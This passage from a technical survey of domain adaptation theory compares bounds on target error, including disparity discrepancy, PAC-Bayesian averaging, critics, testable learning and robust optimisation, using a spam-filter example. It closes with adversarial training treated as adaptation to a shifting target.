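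Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound without λ. It adds the source error, half the HΔH-divergence and the average difference between the two labelling functions, measured in whichever domain makes it smaller. This is the same as the first bound in the 2010 paper, except that it uses a smaller distance between the domains. However, the proof applies that distance to a classifier and a labelling function, which is valid only if the labelling functions belong to H, and the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, the bound can fail. In the earlier example with odd and even scores, half the divergence is 0.01, and both domains can share one labelling rule, which makes the labelling difference 0. The filter that flags nothing has no source errors, so the bound on its target error is 0.01, but its target error is 1 if all target emails are spam.

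### Different proportions of each label

Alignment also causes errors when one label is more common in the target than in the source. Suppose spam makes up 10% of office mail (the source) and 50% of home mail (the target). If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them flags the same share p of messages in both. It mislabels at least |p − 0.1| of the office mail and at least |p − 0.5| of the home mail, and these add up to at least 0.4. So if it makes no errors on the source, it mislabels at least 40% of the target.

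Zhao and colleagues proved a version that also covers imperfect alignment. They measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, the square root of

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

Here KL(P‖M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. Let d_Y be the distance between the label proportions of the two domains and d_Z the distance between their features. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

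ε_S(h∘R) + ε_T(h∘R) ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

The proof has three steps:

- Applying h to the features can't increase the distance between the domains, so the predicted labels are at most d_Z apart.
- Within each domain, the predicted and true label proportions are at most √ε apart, where ε is the error in that domain.
- The triangle inequality then gives d_Y ≤ d_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T, and squaring gives the result, because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

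In the spam example, d_Y² is about 0.147, so with perfect alignment the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.07, while the direct argument gives 0.4. The direct argument also covers imperfect alignment if we subtract half the L1 divergence between the feature distributions. Zhao and colleagues point out that the formula gives 0 for their own counterexample, because half the inputs have label 1 in both domains. Unequal proportions and reversed labels are therefore separate problems, and checking the proportions would not reveal reversed labels.

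The experiments trained DANN to transfer between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three collections of handwritten or photographed digits that contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Stronger alignment would produce this pattern if it forces errors on the target. Ordinary overfitting to the source could also produce it, and the main experiments included no comparison with equal proportions.

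Johansson and colleagues varied the digit proportions directly, using MNIST with all ten digits as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. The source covers every target image, so training on source labels alone should work well. DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more digits. When the target was MNIST-M, which places the digits on colour photographs, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than a network trained only on the source.

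### Lost information and missing overlap

Johansson and colleagues argue that alignment is often a stricter requirement than adaptation needs. If the source contains every kind of target email in reasonable numbers, a learner can reweight the source examples, even when the proportions are very different. Their alternative bound penalises only target inputs that are rare or absent in the source. For a chosen density threshold τ, it has three parts:

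- the source error after reweighting, where each feature value with source density of at least τ gets the weight (target density)/(source density), and all others get the weight 1
- the extra probability that the target gives to feature values whose source density is below τ and whose target density is higher
- a term η for information that R has lost.

They compare the second part with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a common training penalty that measures how far apart two distributions' averages are over a family of smooth functions. In one of their examples, the source covers the target completely but has a different shape. In another, the two overlap only partly. The maximum mean discrepancy is larger in the first example, where adaptation is possible. With τ = 0.2, the new measure is 0 in the first example and 0.33 in the second.

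The term η compares a classifier's errors on the target features under the true target labels with its errors under the source domain's labeling of the same features. It is zero if R is invertible, so that the original input can be recovered from the features. If R merges inputs with different labels, the same feature value can have different labels in the two domains. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, η = 1 for the classifier that is perfect on the source. Like λ, η can't be computed without target labels, so this bound also has one unknown term.

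The same study contains evidence in favour of alignment. After training DANN, Johansson and colleagues froze its features and fitted a new label classifier to the true target labels. The refitted model was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so the aligned features had kept most of the information about the labels. Some classifier on these features therefore has a low target error, but λ_R is low only if the same classifier also has a low source error. In the counterexample with reversed labels, refitting on target labels would give a target error of 0 even though λ_R = 1.

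Earlier results on MNIST-M also suggest that useful shared features exist. Johansson and colleagues cite target accuracies above 55% for networks trained on MNIST alone, above 80% with unlabelled MNIST-M images, and above 95% with target labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue more generally in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that λ can be quite small if the class of classifiers is rich enough. This is reasonable before R is fixed, since a network with many possible features is more likely to include some that suit both domains. However, training may not find those features, and if R maps examples with opposite labels to the same feature value, no classifier applied to R's output can label them all correctly.

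### A distance for one trained classifier

Zhang and colleagues improved a different part of the bound. The HΔH-divergence searches over all pairs of classifiers, although the learner only wants to know about the one it has trained. They therefore fix that classifier h and search over a single other classifier h′:

d_{h,H}(D_S, D_T) = sup_{h′∈H} [ ε_T(h′, h) − ε_S(h′, h) ].

They call this the *disparity discrepancy*. The proof of Theorem 2 changes only where it moves the disagreement between h and h* from the target to the source. The ideal joint hypothesis h* is one of the candidates for h′, so ε_T(h, h*) is at most ε_S(h, h*) + d_{h,H}. The two triangle inequalities stay the same, and the result is

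ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_{h,H}(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The new distance can't exceed half the HΔH-divergence, because it covers only pairs that include h. It also drops the absolute value, so it ignores cases where two classifiers disagree more on the source than on the target. These can't increase the target error. For the threshold filters in the five-score example, where half the HΔH-divergence is 0.4 and λ is 0.2, the results are:

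| Filter | True target error | Disparity discrepancy | New bound | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h_2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| h_3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| h_4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| h_5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| h_6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bound is lower for three filters, but not for h_3, the filter a learner would choose. The more important advantage is that, in training, a network can approximate the supremum with one extra classifier, whereas the HΔH-divergence would require two.

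The full version is for networks that choose among several classes. Such a network gives each class y a score s(x, y) and predicts the class with the highest score. The resulting classifier is h_s. The *margin* at a label y is half the difference between the score of y and the highest score of any other class. The *margin loss* is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least a chosen value ρ, and falls linearly in between. Suppose an email's scores are 2.0 for "work", 1.4 for "newsletter" and 0.5 for "spam", and the correct label is "work". The margin is 0.3, so with ρ = 0.5 the loss is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, even though the prediction is right.

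Let m_D(s′, s) be the average margin loss of s′ under distribution D when the predictions of h_s serve as the labels. The *margin disparity discrepancy*, or MDD, is

MDD_s = sup_{s′} [ m_T(s′, s) − m_S(s′, s) ].

The bound becomes

ε_T(h_s) ≤ ε_S^(ρ)(s) + MDD_s + λ^(ρ),

where (ρ) marks an average margin loss against the true labels, and λ^(ρ) is the smallest sum of source and target margin losses that any scoring function s* can reach.

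Margin loss is not symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality in general, so the 2009 discrepancy distance doesn't cover it. The proof starts from ordinary errors instead. If h_s is wrong on a target input, then either s* is wrong too or the two disagree, and margin loss is never below the corresponding 0-or-1 error. Hence

ε_T(h_s) ≤ ε_T^(ρ)(s*) + m_T(s*, s) ≤ ε_T^(ρ)(s*) + m_S(s*, s) + MDD_s.

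The last step is to bound m_S(s*, s). On source inputs where h_s is right, its prediction is the true label, so s* has the same loss against both. Where h_s is wrong, the loss of s* against its prediction is at most 1. Therefore m_S(s*, s) ≤ ε_S^(ρ)(s*) + ε_S(h_s). The last term is at most ε_S^(ρ)(s), which completes the proof.

With finite samples, Zhang and colleagues' bound also has terms that grow with k²/ρ, where k is the number of classes. A larger margin ρ reduces these terms but makes the margin loss harder to keep low. With 65 classes, k² is 4,225, so the theorem is again more useful as a guide to training than as a numerical guarantee.

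During training, an auxiliary classifier learns to match the main classifier's predictions on the source data and contradict them on the target data. A gradient reversal layer then changes the features to make that task harder. Because the margin loss is difficult to optimise, the method uses smoother losses instead. The table gives average target accuracy on two image collections of everyday objects. CDAN is a variant of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the predicted labels.

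| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| CDAN | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| MDD | 88.9% | 68.1% |

The MDD method was the most accurate on both, and later bounds for adversarial target error build on the same distance. But λ still depends on the features. In the counterexample with reversed labels, the MDD is 0 because the aligned domains are identical. Zhang and colleagues also show that if the auxiliary classifier could be any function, their training loss would be lowest when the two feature distributions match, so unequal label proportions are still a problem.

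### Alignment with stronger pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) retrained several adaptation methods under the same conditions with newer networks of similar size. For transfer from photographs to clip art, the best method improved on training with source labels alone by a relative 20% with ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin, one of the newer networks. Swin trained on source labels alone reached 55.5% accuracy, slightly above the 54.5% that the best adaptation method reached with ResNet-50.

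Adaptation sometimes lowered accuracy. When the task was to recognise types of places in photographs from Asia using labelled American photographs, source-only training with ResNet-50 reached 34.6% accuracy. All four adaptation methods in that comparison did worse, scoring between 26.9% and 33.0%, with MDD at 30.8%. Pretraining the network on photographs of places raised the source-only result to 42.0%, and all four methods again scored lower.

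Kalluri and colleagues also found that using only a quarter of the unlabelled target data usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They see a conflict with Theorem 2, whose sampling term shrinks as the amount of data grows. But an upper bound can fall without the error falling, so the result shows only that the sampling term is a poor guide to how much data these methods need.

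There is less evidence on large language models. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), Tran, Lahni and colleagues trained small networks on the frozen outputs of several language models, using product and restaurant reviews as the source data. On film reviews, no combination of alignment methods raised any model's F1 score by more than 0.003. On financial news, combining DANN with maximum mean discrepancy raised the score of the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) from 0.309 to 0.637, but DANN alone lowered the score of FinBERT, a model pretrained on financial text, from 0.902 to 0.796.

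The financial test had only 93 examples, and most results come from a single run. The starting score of 0.309 is below the 0.38 that a classifier would get by labelling every example positive, so much of the gain may come from correcting a strong bias towards one label. The results are consistent with the idea that alignment helps most when the pretrained features suit the target poorly, but they are too few to establish it.

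Other recent methods use a large pretrained model as a fixed reference. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a smaller network to match the features of DINOv2, a large image model, on both source and target images, instead of matching the domains directly to each other. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) aligns features with typical examples computed by a DINO model. This improves the labelling of parts of street scenes, but by less when the starting method is stronger.

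*Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025) leaves the pretrained features unchanged and adjusts only the class boundary. With R frozen, λ_R really is constant, as was assumed in the early justification for DANN. Its value still can't be known without target labels, and if the pretrained features suit the two domains poorly, adjusting the boundary can't reduce it.

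## Measuring or replacing the unknown joint error, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, some researchers have replaced the unknown joint error λ with another unknown quantity that they considered safer to ignore. Others have kept λ and tried to improve the rest of the bound.

### Averaging over classifiers

Theorem 2 uses the worst pair of classifiers in H, whereas *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) uses an average over pairs. The paper applies PAC-Bayesian theory, in which the learner returns a probability distribution ρ over H rather than a single classifier. The *Gibbs classifier* G_ρ labels an email by drawing a classifier from ρ and giving its answer. The error of G_ρ is the average error of the classifiers in H, weighted by ρ. A majority vote with the same weights has at most twice this error, because at least half the weight is on wrong answers whenever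 the vote is wrong.

Suppose we draw two classifiers independently from ρ and show them the same email. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they make either no mistakes or two. So their average number of mistakes is the probability that they disagree plus twice the probability that both are wrong. Halving this gives

ε_T(G_ρ) = ½ d_T(ρ) + e_T(ρ),

where d_T(ρ) is the probability of disagreement on the target and e_T(ρ) is the probability that both are wrong. The same equation holds on the source, and subtracting one from the other gives the bound

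ε_T(G_ρ) ≤ ε_S(G_ρ) + ½ | d_T(ρ) − d_S(ρ) | + λ_ρ,  with λ_ρ = | e_T(ρ) − e_S(ρ) |.

This proof uses no reference classifier. Estimating the middle term requires no labels and no search over pairs of classifiers, and the term is at most a quarter of the HΔH-divergence. But λ_ρ depends on the target labels. Germain and colleagues assume it is low and neglect it in practice.

Neglecting λ_ρ is riskier than neglecting λ, because λ_ρ depends on the learner's choice of ρ. If ρ puts all its weight on one classifier h, two classifiers drawn from ρ never disagree, and λ_ρ equals the difference between the target and source errors of h. In the five-score example, h_3 has a source error of 0 and a disagreement term of 0, so all of its target error of 0.2 is in λ_ρ. An even mixture of h_3 and h_4 has a target error of 0.1 and a λ_ρ of 0. Yet a learner that minimises the two measurable terms would choose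 h_3, because they add up to 0 for h_3 and 0.1 for the mixture.

The first version of this bound, from 2013, was looser and did not become tight when the two domains were identical. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) extends the improved version to several sources.

The 2017 paper also has a second bound, whose unknown terms do not depend on ρ. In its simplest form,

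ε_T(G_ρ) ≤ ½ d_T(ρ) + β e_S(ρ) + η.

Here β is the largest ratio of target to source probability for any labelled example that occurs in the source. The term η is the total probability of labelled examples that occur only in the target, times the highest error that any classifier in H has on them. In the five-score example, β is 3. An email with score 3 and the label "not spam" occurs only in the target, so η is 0.2. The bound for h_3 is then 0 + 0 + 0.2, which equals its true target error, but calculating η required the target labels. Under covariate shift, if the source contains every input that the target does, η is 0 and unlabelled data are enough to estimate β.

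### Trained models in place of the true labels

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, use trained models as substitutes for the missing labels. They take a set P of *check models* and apply the triangle inequality with the best of them as the reference classifier:

ε_T(h) ≤ sup_{h′∈P} ε_T(h, h′) + inf_{h′∈P} ε_T(h′).

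The first term is the largest disagreement between h and any check model on the target. It needs no labels, and Chuang and colleagues use it as their estimate of the target error. The second term is the target error of the best check model, which they assume to be small.

The estimate for h_3 depends heavily on which models P contains. In the five-score example, the estimate is 0.2, which is correct, if P contains only h_3 and h_4, but 0 if P contains only h_3. If P contains all six filters, the estimate is 0.8, because h_3 and h_6 disagree on 80% of target emails. P should therefore contain at least one good model and no unnecessarily bad ones.

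Chuang and colleagues define P as the set of networks that have a low source error and well-aligned features, as in DANN. To estimate the largest disagreement, they train one of these networks further so that it disagrees with h on the target, penalizing any increase in its source error or in the distance between the domains. The method assumes that at least one network in P has a low target error. In the 2019 counterexample with reversed labels, a network can meet both criteria and be wrong on every target input.

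Such failures seem more likely when the feature extractor is very flexible. When Chuang and colleagues added layers to the feature extractor of a DANN trained to transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, the target error fell and then rose, ending 19.8% above its lowest value. They therefore limit the depth of the feature extractor in their check models.

They compared their estimates with two alternatives that each add a term to the source error. The first adds an estimate of the divergence in Theorem 2 and leaves out λ. The second adds the drop in the network's average confidence from source to target. The table gives the average absolute difference between the estimated and true target error over twelve pairs of digit collections and six pairs of object collections.

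| Models under evaluation | Check models | Source error plus divergence | Source error plus confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, source training only | 0.073 | 0.450 | 0.406 |
| Objects, source training only | 0.034 | 0.281 | 0.106 |
| Digits, DANN | 0.043 | 0.124 | 0.242 |
| Objects, DANN | 0.021 | 0.114 | 0.088 |

Estimates based on the divergence were usually too high, and those based on confidence were too low. The check models did much better than both, but an average difference does not show how often an estimate was below the true error. In the last two rows, the check models and the models under evaluation were also trained in similar ways. If they all made the same mistakes, they would not disagree about them, and the estimate would be too low.

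### A critic that disagrees only on the target

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, wanted an upper bound rather than an estimate. For a trained classifier h, they look for a *critic* h′ that agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. The *disagreement discrepancy* measures how well the critic does this:

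Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If the critic's answers were the true labels, Δ(h, h′) would be exactly the rise in the error of h from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the actual rise is no larger:

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

Under this condition, with n_S source and n_T target examples that played no part in training, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

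ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

The sampling term is small because the held-out data are used to evaluate only one fixed critic. With 5,000 examples per domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.04, compared with 9.7 in the earlier calculation for Theorem 2.

The largest Δ(h, h′) over H is the disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues, so apart from sampling, this bound is theirs without λ. If some classifier in H labels every input in both domains correctly, λ is 0 and the best critic in H satisfies the condition. The condition can also hold when λ is above 0. In the five-score example, λ is 0.2, but the condition holds for all six filters, and the bound for h_3 falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

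Rosenfeld and Garg point out that their condition is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling term. Nobody can confirm the condition for a new target without labels. They argue for it on the grounds that the true labelling rule, unlike the critic, was not chosen to make h fail. They also cite evidence that simple classifiers on a pretrained network's features can remain accurate after a shift. They therefore use linear classifiers as critics, applied to either the network's features or its *logits*, the scores it gives to each class.

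They tested the bound with δ = 0.01 on 11 image collections, including photographs, satellite images and medical scans. In the table, coverage is the share of shifts for which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The "aligned" columns are for networks trained with DANN or CDAN.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage, aligned | Average difference from true error | Average difference, aligned |
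|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 100% | 0.281 | 0.192 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 75.0% | 0.150 | 0.094 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 18.3% | 0.067 | 0.084 |

Thresholded confidence, an earlier method, was closer to the true error on average for ordinary networks, but underestimated it for most shifts. The critic on all features never underestimated the error, but its bounds were on average 28 percentage points too high for ordinary networks. Part of the excess comes from small samples. Some targets had as few as 68 test images, which makes the sampling term alone at least 18 percentage points.

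Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted the lower coverage for aligned networks. A critic with discrepancy Δ can serve as a domain classifier by labeling an input "target" when it disagrees with h and "source" otherwise. If the two domains are equally common, its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. Training against a domain classifier therefore leaves no critic with a large discrepancy, so the bound falls whether or not the true target error does.

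Poor training of the critic has the same effect. Earlier methods trained networks to disagree with losses that could be very low even when the networks agreed. Rosenfeld and Garg designed a loss that is always at least as large as the rate of agreement, and training with it produced larger discrepancies.

### Letting the learner refuse

The methods so far always return an answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner to refuse. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects the data or accepts them and returns a classifier h. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two requirements:

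- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the target error of h is at most a constant times λ, plus a chosen accuracy ε.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The definition places no restriction on the target, but it allows a learner to reject any change in the inputs, even a harmless one. A practical method therefore has to accept more than completeness requires.

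If computing time does not matter, a learner can meet both requirements by fitting the source labels and rejecting unless the HΔH-divergence is close to 0. When it accepts, its target error is at most about 2λ by Theorem 2. But all known ways of computing the divergence take exponential time, even for half-spaces. Klivans and colleagues replace the divergence with a faster test that compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to k features. If the target's moments are close to the source distribution's, the learner fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses its sign as the classifier.

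The test works for classes in which every classifier lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close on the source. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the source and target moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target.

For half-spaces in d dimensions and a Gaussian source, this takes time of roughly d^(1/ε²). It guarantees a target error of at most 32λ + ε, which is useless when λ exceeds about 3%. When λ is 0, Klivans and colleagues have a faster method whose running time grows as d^(log(1/ε)).

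Klivans and colleagues also prove that no learner can remove λ from the guarantee. The proof again uses two cases that look the same to the learner. In both, some classifier in H fits the source labels perfectly and the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so by completeness the learner has to accept. If the target labels match the source labels, λ is 0 and the target error must be at most ε. If the target labels are all reversed, λ is 1 and the same classifier has a target error of at least 1 − ε, so no guarantee can multiply λ by a constant much below 1. They call the case contrived because the source contains too little information about the target.

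Even when λ is 0, the learner may need too much data. For monotone rules over d yes-or-no features, such as a spam rule in which adding a suspicious word never makes a message legitimate, any learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from one of the domains. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion. The same lower bound applies to convex sets under a Gaussian source. When d is large, learning either class without a change of domain takes far fewer examples, so the extra examples are needed to certify the target.

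*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient methods of this type for predicting numerical values, including with simple neural networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, if the methods have to work for every source distribution, an efficient learner that can reject a whole target can be turned into one that rejects individual inputs, and vice versa. Rejecting individual inputs was already known to be computationally hard for half-spaces, so efficient testable learning has to assume something about the source distribution.

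### Reducing the guarantee to λ

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that the multiple of λ can be 1. The standard guarantee was λ plus the lowest source error in H, plus ε. He removed the middle term by replacing the source error and the divergence with a single quantity, the *shift multiaccuracy error*:

SMAE(h) = sup_{f∈H} [ ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f) ].

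It is small if no classifier f in H disagrees with h on the target much more often than f errs on the source. Computing it requires source labels but no target labels. The ideal joint hypothesis h* is one of the candidates for f, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h).

Unlike the proof of Theorem 2, this one goes directly from h* to the source labels, so the source error of h never enters.

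In the five-score example, the bound for h_3 is still 0.6, but the bound for h_4 falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The filter with the lowest bound is now h_4, which makes no errors on the target, whereas under Theorem 2 it was h_3. This improvement does not come from knowledge of the target labels, though. If the new user followed the same rule as the old users, minimising SMAE would still select h_4, which would then mislabel 20% of target emails, while h_3 would mislabel none. Minimising SMAE protects against classifiers that are plausible on the source and would disagree with h on the target.

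A classifier with a smaller bound can also have a higher error. Suppose the two domains are identical, H contains the reverse of each of its classifiers, and the best classifier in H mislabels a random 10% of examples. The joint error λ is then 20%. The best classifier has an SMAE of 10%, so its new bound is 30%, the same as Theorem 2's. A classifier that reverses the best classifier's answer on a random 10% of examples has an SMAE of 0 and a bound of 20%, but its true error is 18%, compared with 10% for the best classifier.

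Stavropoulos also proves limits on this stronger form of testable learning. For half-spaces and a Gaussian source, any method that uses the data only through estimated averages needs at least about d^(1/ε) time, while the best known method takes about d^(1/ε²). The number of examples required depends on the Rademacher complexity of H. These results do not give λ a numerical value, and he notes that estimating it generally requires target labels.

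### Assuming that the target is close to the source

*Distributionally robust optimisation* chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within a radius r of the source data, without using an ideal classifier. The radius is usually a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss of such a decision on one particular target. Let W be the distance between source and target, J_S the lowest possible expected loss on the source, and L the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. Apart from sampling terms, ordinary training has an expected target loss of at most J_S + L·W. For the robust method, the bound is

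J_S + L · (distance from the target to the nearest distribution within radius r of the source) + Λ_r,

where Λ_r is the largest rise in the loss of the best source decision within that radius. Once r reaches W, the middle term is 0, but Λ_r keeps growing.

This trade does not always help a robust method. In an example from Li and colleagues, the learner picks x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in the source. The best source decision is x = 1, with a loss of 0. If z is 1.5 in the target, W and the target loss are both 0.5, so the bound for ordinary training is exact. With r = 0.2, the robust bound is also 0.5 (0.3 + 0.2), and the method still chooses x = 1. With r = 0.8, the robust bound rises to 0.8. The robust bound is lower than the ordinary one only when the loss of the best source decision rises more slowly than the maximum rate L.

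Although λ is absent, the target labels still matter. In classification, W depends on both inputs and labels, so unlabelled target inputs give only a lower limit on it. The loss must also change gradually as the input moves, but a classifier's 0-or-1 error jumps between two values. Li and colleagues say that reliable learning is generally impossible without some information about the shift, and they choose r using either the shift's size or its direction. When only the size is known, their analysis favours the robust method above. When the direction is known but the size is greatly underestimated, it can favour *robust satisficing*, which limits how fast the loss may rise with distance instead of fixing a radius.

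### What each approach assumes

The approaches can be compared directly on the earlier example, where source scores are odd and target scores are even. The filter being evaluated flags nothing, so it makes no errors on the source. Every quantity that the first four approaches in the table can measure is 0 or close to it, and the two sets of scores are only one step apart. The last two columns show the quantity that each approach does not measure.

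| Approach | Assumption in place of a small λ | All target emails are spam | No target email is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (Germain and colleagues) | Two classifiers drawn from ρ are both wrong about equally often in the two domains | λ_ρ = 1 | λ_ρ = 0 |
| Check models (Chuang and colleagues) | At least one check model has a low target error | Lowest target error = 1 | Lowest target error = 0 |
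| Critic (Rosenfeld and Garg) | Error rises no more than it would if the critic were right | Actual rise = 1 | Actual rise = 0 |
| Testable learning (Klivans and colleagues; Stavropoulos) | None, because λ stays in the guarantee | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
| Robust optimisation (Li and colleagues) | The labelled target lies within a known distance of the source | Distance of at least 1, if changing a label counts as 1 | Distance of one score step |

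Past shifts whose labels later became available can provide evidence for some of these assumptions. The 98.9% coverage of the critic on logits is such evidence, and it applies to similar images and to networks trained without alignment. Earlier shifts could also suggest a radius for robust optimisation. Testable learning does not require evidence from past shifts, because its guarantee holds for any target labels. However, if a learner accepts the emails above, its error is guaranteed only to be at most λ + ε, where λ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

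## From ordinary target error to adversarial target error, 2018 to 2024

The bounds so far compare the source with a target that stays fixed during training. An attacker who alters inputs also creates a new distribution, and since 2018 several groups have treated it as the target domain and clean examples as the source.

### Adversarial examples as a target domain

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, used this idea to fix a weakness of fast adversarial training. The fastest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step and changes nearly every pixel by the full allowed amount. A network trained on such images may learn to resist this attack and little else. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, one network classified 88.8% of images correctly under the single-step attack but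 only 7.4% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

Song and colleagues added penalties for differences between the network's logits on clean and altered images, in both mean and covariance, and a loss that draws images of the same class together. Accuracy under the two attacks became 78.2% and 68.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. The altered images have labels here, because an altered picture of a shoe still shows a shoe, but the learner has no examples of attacks that were not used in training.

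Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, wrote Theorem 2 for this case. Let D be the distribution of clean examples. Let Q_h be the distribution that results when an attacker replaces each x by a version in B(x) that h misclassifies, if there is one, and keeps the label. The error of h on Q_h is then its robust error, so

ε^rob(h) ≤ ε_D(h) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D, Q_h) + λ(D, Q_h),

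where λ(D, Q_h) is the joint error on D and Q_h. Bashivan and colleagues write this last term as a constant and train the features against a domain classifier that tries to tell clean images from altered ones.

They argue that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on robust error, because practical attacks miss some mistakes, and that their method minimises an upper bound. But their method also uses a practical attack to produce the altered images, so it estimates the divergence for that attack alone. It leaves out the joint error too, so the sum it minimises can be lower than the robust error.

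*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) starts from the 2009 bound of Mansour and colleagues, which uses two ideal classifiers. In this setting, one is for clean examples and the other is for altered ones. The paper's method, DIAL, adds the domain classifier of a domain-adversarial network to existing forms of adversarial training, including TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on a clean image and its altered version.

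On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), TRADES had 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Adding the domain classifier raised this to 53.8%. Another version of DIAL was more accurate than plain adversarial training on clean images (89.6% against 85.1%) but 1.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The method of Song and colleagues reached 40.1% in the same test, against 51.5% for plain adversarial training with a multi-step attack. Aligning the two distributions seems to help a little when the training attack is already strong, but it does not replace a strong attack.

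### A target that moves with the classifier

The joint error in the bound is not really a constant, because Q_h depends on h. The five-score example, restricted to the old users' mail, shows how much this matters. Scores 1 to 5 have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and messages scoring 3 or more are spam. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower any score by one point, and leaves an email alone if no change would cause a new mistake.

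h_3 flags scores of 3 and above, so the attacker moves legitimate mail from 2 to 3 and spam from 3 to 2. Against h_4, the attacker moves spam from 4 to 3, and spam that already scores 3 gets through unaltered.

| | h_3 | h_4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean mail | 0 | 0.2 |
| Half the divergence between clean and altered mail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Joint error λ(D, Q_h) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bound | 0.5 | 0.3 |
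| Robust error | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The bound is exact for both filters. But for h_3, the two terms that alignment methods reduce add up to only 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 is joint error. After the attack on h_3, every email with score 2 is spam and every email with score 3 is legitimate, the reverse of the original rule. Levi and colleagues assume that clean and altered examples share one labelling function, which rules out such cases. The assumption is plausible for images if the permitted changes are too small to alter their true class.

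Suppose the learner repeatedly chooses the best filter for the latest altered mail. Starting from h_3, it finds that h_4 makes the fewest mistakes on the mail aimed at h_3, with an error of 0.2. It switches to h_4, the attacker adapts, and the error rises to 0.3. But h_3 makes no mistakes on the mail aimed at h_4, so the learner switches back, the attacker adapts again, and the error rises to 0.5. This cycle never ends, even though h_4 has the lowest robust error of the six filters.

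The ideal classifier for one altered distribution can therefore be a poor choice against an attacker who responds to that classifier. Levi and colleagues call the classifier with the lowest error on the altered distribution the "optimal robust function", which is h_3 for the mail aimed at h_4.

Neural networks change in small steps instead of jumping between two filters, so their training doesn't have to cycle. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) bound the robust loss of the final network by following these steps. At step t, the learner generates altered examples against the current network h_{t−1} and updates it to h_t. Let a_t be the loss of h_t on those examples, and let s_t be a limit on how much this loss can rise when the attacker aims at h_t instead. The robust loss of h_t is then at most a_t + s_t.

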